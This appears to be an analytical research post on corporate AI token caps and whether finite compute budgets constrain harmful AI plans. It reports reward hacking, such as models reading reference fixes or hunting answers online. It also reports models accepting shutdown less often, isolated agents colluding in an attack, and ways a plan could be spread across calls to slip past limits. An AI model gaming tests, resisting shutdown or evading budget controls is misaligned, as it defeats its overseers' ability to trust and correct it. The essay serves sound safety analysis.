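
Ramp's Glyman called flat token budgets "a bit of a silly way of doing things". He would give more money to someone who turns $1,000 of tokens into $10,000, and question someone who spends $1,000 preparing for the week's meetings. SemiAnalysis sets no limits for its own staff because its top performers use the most tokens. Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject, since SemiAnalysis sells forecasts of AI demand and Ramp sells software that lets companies set spending limits by team, project or access key.

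In announcing that software, Ramp (2026) claims that the quarter of its customers who spend most on AI have doubled their revenue since 2023 because they know where AI creates value. But growth may well have caused the spending, since fast-growing technology companies have more money to spend on AI and more programming for it to do.

### Whether the caps cost companies anything

No company has published evidence on whether its cap did harm. eWeek's *Apple Reportedly Cuts Engineers’ AI Spending Cap by 33%* (2026), for example, notes that Apple has disclosed neither its savings nor any change in productivity. Apple's cut from $300 to $200 a day would not affect an engineer who was spending $150. Some Apple employees told Gurman that few of them had used the full $300, and Huang and colleagues found that most staff at many companies stay well below their limits. Caps like these affect a small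 number of heavy users, and a company-wide average could easily miss a loss in their productivity.

Uber has published the most detail. Between February and August, weekly requests to its agents grew 9.4-fold, while total spending stayed roughly stable from April. Medisetty credits better engineering for this. One database query had used 1.4 million tokens because the agent read every intermediate result. When the agent wrote a short program to run the query, it used 900 tokens. Uber also made medium the default reasoning effort and ran subagents on a cheaper model. With the model held constant, the cost per session fell 52% from its June peak.

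This is good evidence for Drexler's expectation that companies under cost pressure will remove waste, but poor evidence about caps. Naga said costs had fallen "not because we've restricted access", and Uber has not shown what its engineers would have produced with a larger AI budget. If Uber could not measure what the tokens added to its products, as Macdonald complained in May, it also could not measure what it lost by limiting them.

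Uber's cap seems to have become looser within three months. According to Medisetty's August account, each employee has one spending tier that covers all their interactive tools, with alerts at 50%, 80% and 100% of expected spending. Moving to a higher tier requires a manager's approval. Uber chose this system "to avoid imposing strict caps". Bloomberg still listed the $1,500 limit in November, and Uber has not announced its end, so the limit and the tiers may overlap. Apple, by contrast, was planning further cuts.

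Ramp's heaviest spenders cut back only briefly, if at all. Their spending per employee fell by about 13% between July and August, according to figures Ramp published in October, but then passed July's level and reached about $10,200 in October. Summer holidays may explain part of the dip. Tokens also became much cheaper over those months, so each employee was probably using far more of them in October than in July.

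Competition in 2026 made companies examine what they got for their money, but it did not lead the biggest buyers to accept less computing. It is still unknown whether a company could keep a strict limit for years while its rivals did not. Uber's and Apple's caps were only months old in November, and neither company has published a comparison of similar teams with different limits.

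## Whether an adjustable but finite budget still limits dangerous plans

Almost any budget that a company sets is finite, even if a manager can raise it, so it meets the 2019 proposal's requirement of bounded resources. Whether it also prevents dangerous plans depends on three premises:

1. Working out a harmful plan outside the task uses computing.
2. The budget leaves little computing beyond what the task needs.
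3. Limits on the parts of a system also limit the whole system.

If all three are true, a system cannot work out an elaborate harmful plan, whatever goals it has. Drexler argues directly for the first two. For the third, he argues that a component cannot pass on information it doesn't have, however the components communicate. He gives no similar argument for computing.

### How much computing a harmful plan needs

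Some harmful plans clearly need many tokens. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an agent given 100,000 tokens for a software repair could not also have carried out that attack.

But a plan can add far fewer tokens than it would take on its own, because the task may already include some of the work. If the plan alone would take *H* tokens and the task covers *O* of them, the plan adds *H* − *O*. Suppose an agent is checking a program for security problems. Planning an attack from scratch might take 15,000 tokens, including 13,000 to find a weakness. Finding weaknesses is already the agent's job, so the attack plan adds only 2,000 tokens. Translation has almost no overlap with a plan to gain power, but testing security, trading shares or training other models has much more. Training also lowers *H*, because a language model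 has learned from many accounts of fraud and break-ins, and recalling a known method takes fewer tokens than inventing one.

A harmful shortcut can use less compute than the task it replaces. Suppose an agent can repair a program honestly in 50,000 tokens, with a 60% chance of passing the tests, or copy the expected answers from a file in 2,000 tokens, with a 95% chance. If training gives a reward of 1 for passing and nothing otherwise, copying earns 0.35 more on average. If training also deducts 0.00001 per token, honest work earns 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 and copying earns 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93, so the token penalty widens the gap to 0.83. Any budget large enough for the honest repair is also large enough for the shortcut.

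Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. Models do seem to take a shortcut less often when it requires more effort. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports tests of five models on the word game Wordle, with the solution hidden among the agent's files. The six difficulty levels ranged from an easily found file to an encrypted one deep in a crowded set of folders, and each model played 30 times at each level. Cheating became less common as the file got harder to reach. Two models cheated every time at the easiest level and never at the others.

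This supports the first premise, although the harder levels also required more skill, so the models may have been unable to cheat rather than deterred by the effort. Either way, developers can discourage a shortcut by making it harder, and they can hide the answers without reducing the computing available for honest work.

### What happens to spare computing

Ordinary limits can leave much of a model's budget unspent. Sun and colleagues capped each software repair at 250 model calls, 32,000 output tokens per call and $5 in total. On the repairs that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every effort level, it left an average of about 95% of the money unspent at low effort and 75% at xhigh.

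Tighter limits also stop legitimate work. In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how long models usually took to answer mathematics and science questions, then gave them three-quarters of that time and a timer they could check. GPT-5.1 finished only 33% to 48% of the questions on time, depending on the test. A small model that the researchers had trained to work to deadlines finished 52% to 56%. Better search methods, such as the one Li and colleagues developed, also make a fixed limit less restrictive over time.

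Spare computing is dangerous only if a model uses it to do harm. Sun and colleagues found that much of the extra work at higher effort was checking. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest reasoning levels, the average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3.

Higher effort also changed how models looked for answers. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, each project's saved history could contain the official fix. The researchers removed the history, restricted internet access and reran the same 44 tasks. GPT-5.6-sol still tried to find the answers online, but the restrictions blocked its attempts.

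| GPT-5.6-sol | Low effort | Xhigh effort |
|---|---|---|
| Read the reference fix, original test | 15.9% | 75.0% |
| Tried to find the answer online, corrected test | 9.1% | 68.2% |
| Solved the task, original test | 61.4% | 77.3% |
| Solved the task, corrected test | 59.1% | 59.1% |

Once the answers were inaccessible, xhigh solved no more tasks than low. Each task was run only once at each level, so this result could be partly luck. But the number of tasks in which the model read the fix rose from 7 to 33, which is probably too large a rise to be luck.

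The result shows a change of method rather than a long-range plan. Reading a project's history takes only a command or two, and human engineers often do it. The agent was still trying to complete the repair, and nothing in the results suggests that it had another aim. Even so, a developer who tested the model only at low effort would have seen this behavior on about one task in six, while customers who chose xhigh would have seen it on three in four.

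Other studies find a weaker and less consistent effect of effort. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that all the models tested at both high and low effort exploited flaws more often at high effort, but the error bars overlapped in three of six cases. Two Claude models had their highest or joint-highest rates with reasoning turned off. The direction of the effect also depended on the setting. In a simulated sales task, more effort made the Claude models exploit flaws less and OpenAI's o3 exploit them more. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports that shortcuts became more common as problems got harder and as computing increased. In a training experiment, the same paper traced this kind of behavior to an imperfect checker and found that a stricter checker removed the incentive.

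More reasoning can also make a model safer. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on requests whose harmful purpose became clear only when the model combined pieces of a long text. The model responded safely 7% of the time at low reasoning effort, 60% at medium and 76% at high, mainly because it recognized the harm more often at higher effort. A strict limit on reasoning would have made this model more dangerous.

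In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as how they felt about being unplugged in favor of a better assistant. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and hardly changed for DeepSeek-R1. Most of the other safety tests showed flat or noisy trends. The answers about being turned off are statements rather than actions, and Claude often expressed doubt about whether its stated preference was real. The researchers recommend testing models at many reasoning lengths, which seems sensible given how much the trend varies between models.

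A model's training may matter more than its budget. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found almost no exploits by models with broad safety training, such as the Claude 4.5 series, and higher rates among models trained mainly through reinforcement learning on reasoning, such as o3. Exploits generally became more common as tasks grew from two steps to seven, with a sharp rise at the fifth. The paper attributes that rise to the work introduced at that step, which involves hidden tests or recalculating a grade. The longer tasks therefore offered new opportunities to cheat as well as more room for planning.

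### Whether long reasoning stays on course

A long harmful plan also requires the model to keep pursuing the same aim. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether models fail consistently or erratically. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is a consistent error in one direction, as one would expect from a system pursuing the wrong goal. Variance is inconsistency between attempts at the same task. The researchers call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". Suppose one agent misses a target by 2 on average, with a variance of 1. Its error is 2² + 1 = 5, and its incoherence is 1/5, or 20%. A second agent has the same variance but misses by 0.5 on average. Its error is 0.5² + 1 = 1.25, and its incoherence is 80%.

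The researchers collected at least 30 answers to most questions in tests of science, general knowledge, software repair and safety. Models' errors were more incoherent on questions where they reasoned for longer, and in longer attempts at the same question. The researchers expect advanced AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it steadily pursues a bad goal. If so, many long harmful plans would fail before they reached any budget limit.

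Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced it much more. If bias² is 1 and variance is 4, incoherence is 80%. Averaging 16 independent answers cuts the variance to 0.25 and the incoherence to 20%, while the bias stays the same. Extra compute can therefore reduce random errors without reducing systematic ones. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is often impractical for actions in the world, which an agent can't undo and repeat.

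Critics dispute what the measurements imply. RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper measures incoherence only as a share of the error. In the example above, the second agent is more "incoherent" than the first because its systematic errors are smaller, not because it behaves more erratically. RobertM also argues that the paper largely assumes models won't deliberately deceive people. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the questions could explain the link between incoherence and length, because a long plausible argument can justify more of the possible answers than a short one.

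Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks had well-specified goals, and they worry that systematic error would dominate where training rewards the wrong thing. This concern matters for reward hacking. GPT-5.6-sol read the reference fix on three-quarters of tasks, which looks more like a consistent habit than a series of accidents. The evidence so far is too weak to justify relying on long plans to fail on their own.

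### How many small budgets add up

Limits on single calls allow a great deal of computing in total. If an agent makes 500 calls of up to 200,000 tokens each, the whole job can use

500 × 200,000 = 100 million tokens

A plan can be spread across many calls. One call can work out a step, record the result and the next step in a 500-token note, and pass the note on. The note takes up 0.25% of the next call's limit. If each call also uses 1% of its tokens on a plan unrelated to the job, that plan gets only 2,000 tokens per call but a million over the whole job.

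Drexler's point about information still holds, since a note can't contain a password that no call has received. But a note passes on the results of earlier computation, so the next call can continue without repeating the work. Context compaction keeps legitimate tasks going in the same way.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that divided a million-step task into the smallest possible pieces and gave them to many small agents, each doing only a tiny part. The paper leaves to future work the harder case in which models must also work out how to divide the task. The system's design also has a safety advantage, because people can monitor each agent as it works.

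A plan that passes through many notes is fragile. If each of the 499 handovers has a 1% chance of losing the plan, the plan reaches the last call with probability 0.99⁴⁹⁹, or about 0.7%. If the chance of loss is 0.1%, that probability rises to about 61%. Developers are working to make handovers more reliable so that legitimate instructions survive long runs, but this would also help a harmful plan survive.

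The calls can belong to different agents. After an incident in July 2026, METR found that OpenAI agents supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and that many had joined an attack on another company.

### Budgets that agents cannot multiply

The third premise can be made true for the total amount of computing if agents have to share one budget. Suppose an agent has a budget *B*, uses *c* itself and gives its helpers budgets *B*₁, *B*₂ and so on. The rule is

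*c* + *B*₁ + *B*₂ + … ≤ *B*

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that if every agent follows this rule and stays within its own budget, their combined use stays within the main agent's budget, however often they retry. The proof starts with agents that have no helpers, which stay within their budgets by assumption. An agent one level up uses at most *c* plus its helpers' budgets, and the rule keeps that sum within *B*. The same step applies at each higher level. Software can check the budgets before the first call.

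For example, a main agent with a million tokens might keep 200,000 and give eight helpers 100,000 each. A helper can pass on part of its 100,000, but the total never exceeds a million. If each helper instead received its own copy of the million-token limit, the total could reach nine million.

In practice, the budget is not enforced exactly. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) sets out a similar rule, but its software checks spending only between actions. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that a single call can therefore exceed the budget before the software measures its usage. For example, a job that has used 299,000 of its 300,000 tokens could end at almost 500,000 if its next call may use 200,000. Stopping a call partway through would require support from the model's provider. Reserving tokens before each call prevents the overshoot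 but blocks some calls that would have stayed within the budget.

Explicit limits can also make the second premise more realistic. In Ye and Tan's tests, such limits cut token use by 90% and reduced its variance by a factor of 525. When similar jobs use similar numbers of tokens, an owner can set a limit closer to what each job needs and cut off fewer jobs.

A shared budget doesn't control how agents use it. The main agent's owner can still raise the total, and the rule covers only computing that the software counts. An agent that could buy computing from another company, or persuade a person to run something for it, would avoid the limit.

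### What still protects against harmful plans

A finite cap ends a run whatever the agent is doing. An agent that diverts 1% of a 100-million-token run has a million tokens for an unrelated plan. With a cap of 10 million, the same 1% is 100,000 tokens, so the agent needs ten runs to do the same planning, and its notes have to survive between them. If the owner erases the notes after each run, the agent has to start again. A request for more budget is also a chance to review the run, although company managers have mostly used such requests to judge whether the work is worth the money.

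Drexler relies on narrow goals as well as small budgets, and narrow goals may be the better protection as budgets grow. A translation system whose goal ends with the current sentence would have no reason to seek power, even with a million spare tokens. But it is difficult to train a model to have such a goal. Narrow goals also don't prevent shortcuts, since a model that aims only to pass one test can do so by copying the answer. Drexler therefore suggests that developers penalize unintended effects on people as well as the use of resources. Such a penalty could discourage a harmful shortcut, but only if developers can detect the harm.

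Drexler's other safeguard, separate roles, applies to the 500-call job. He lists conditions that make it easier for AI systems to collude, including similar systems, shared histories and objectives, and repeated decisions that all of them can see. An agent that calls the same model 500 times and passes along a full record meets them all. Drexler's separate proposers and critics, with no shared memory, would avoid most of these conditions. A critic from another developer could read the notes passed between calls and look for instructions unrelated to the job. Drexler also concedes that some combinations of individually stable components could behave unexpectedly and harmfully, and he advises developers to avoid them.

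These protections don't depend on a small budget, though some of them require extra computing. Having a second model read every note uses more, as does repeating work because the first agent's memory is gone. A company that cuts its budget too far may remove the checks before reducing the amount of work its agents do.

### Comparing the limits

The limits differ in what they stop and in how much useful work they prevent.

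| Limit | What it stops | What it leaves open | Useful work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per call | One very long line of reasoning | Plans spread over many calls | Answers cut off partway, and problems that need long reasoning |
| Per task | Any activity too large for the whole budget | Shortcuts, small plans and further tasks | Legitimate tasks of the same length |
| On delegation | Helpers that multiply the main agent's budget | Misuse within the total, and computing from elsewhere | Tokens stuck with helpers that don't need them |

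Limits on each call are the weakest protection against a long plan, because ordinary agent software makes as many calls as the job requires. They protect better if the owner also erases the record between calls, but erasing it does the most damage to work that depends on earlier results, such as the hard mathematics in AISI's tests.

A limit on the whole task stops the largest plans. A limit of 10 million tokens would have prevented AISI's simulated network attack, but it would also have prevented OpenAI's 25-hour coding project. A deadline limits plans less reliably because the number of actions an agent can take depends on how fast its tools respond. In two minutes, an agent can take up to 60 actions if each response takes two seconds, but only two if each takes 50 seconds. Ma and colleagues found that with fast tools, a smaller model could outperform a larger one within the same deadline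 because it had time for more actions.

The rule for delegation wastes tokens unless helpers can return what they don't use, as they can in Ye and Tan's system. Suppose eight helpers have 100,000 tokens each, seven of them use 20,000, and the eighth needs 150,000. Without returns, the eighth fails even though the others have 560,000 left between them. With returns, it can finish within the same total budget, so an owner who already limits the whole task loses little by adding this rule.

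None of these limits would have prevented GPT-5.6-sol from reading the reference fix, because reading it took very little computing. Removing the project's history and restricting internet access prevented this at every effort level, though the model kept trying. Drexler also proposed restricting a system's information and tools and monitoring which services it requests. For example, a request for instructions to make a nerve poison should raise an alarm if it comes from a system that plans food deliveries. Such restrictions can block a harmful action that takes only a few tokens, but they can also prevent useful work, since a software engineer often has good reason to read a project's history.
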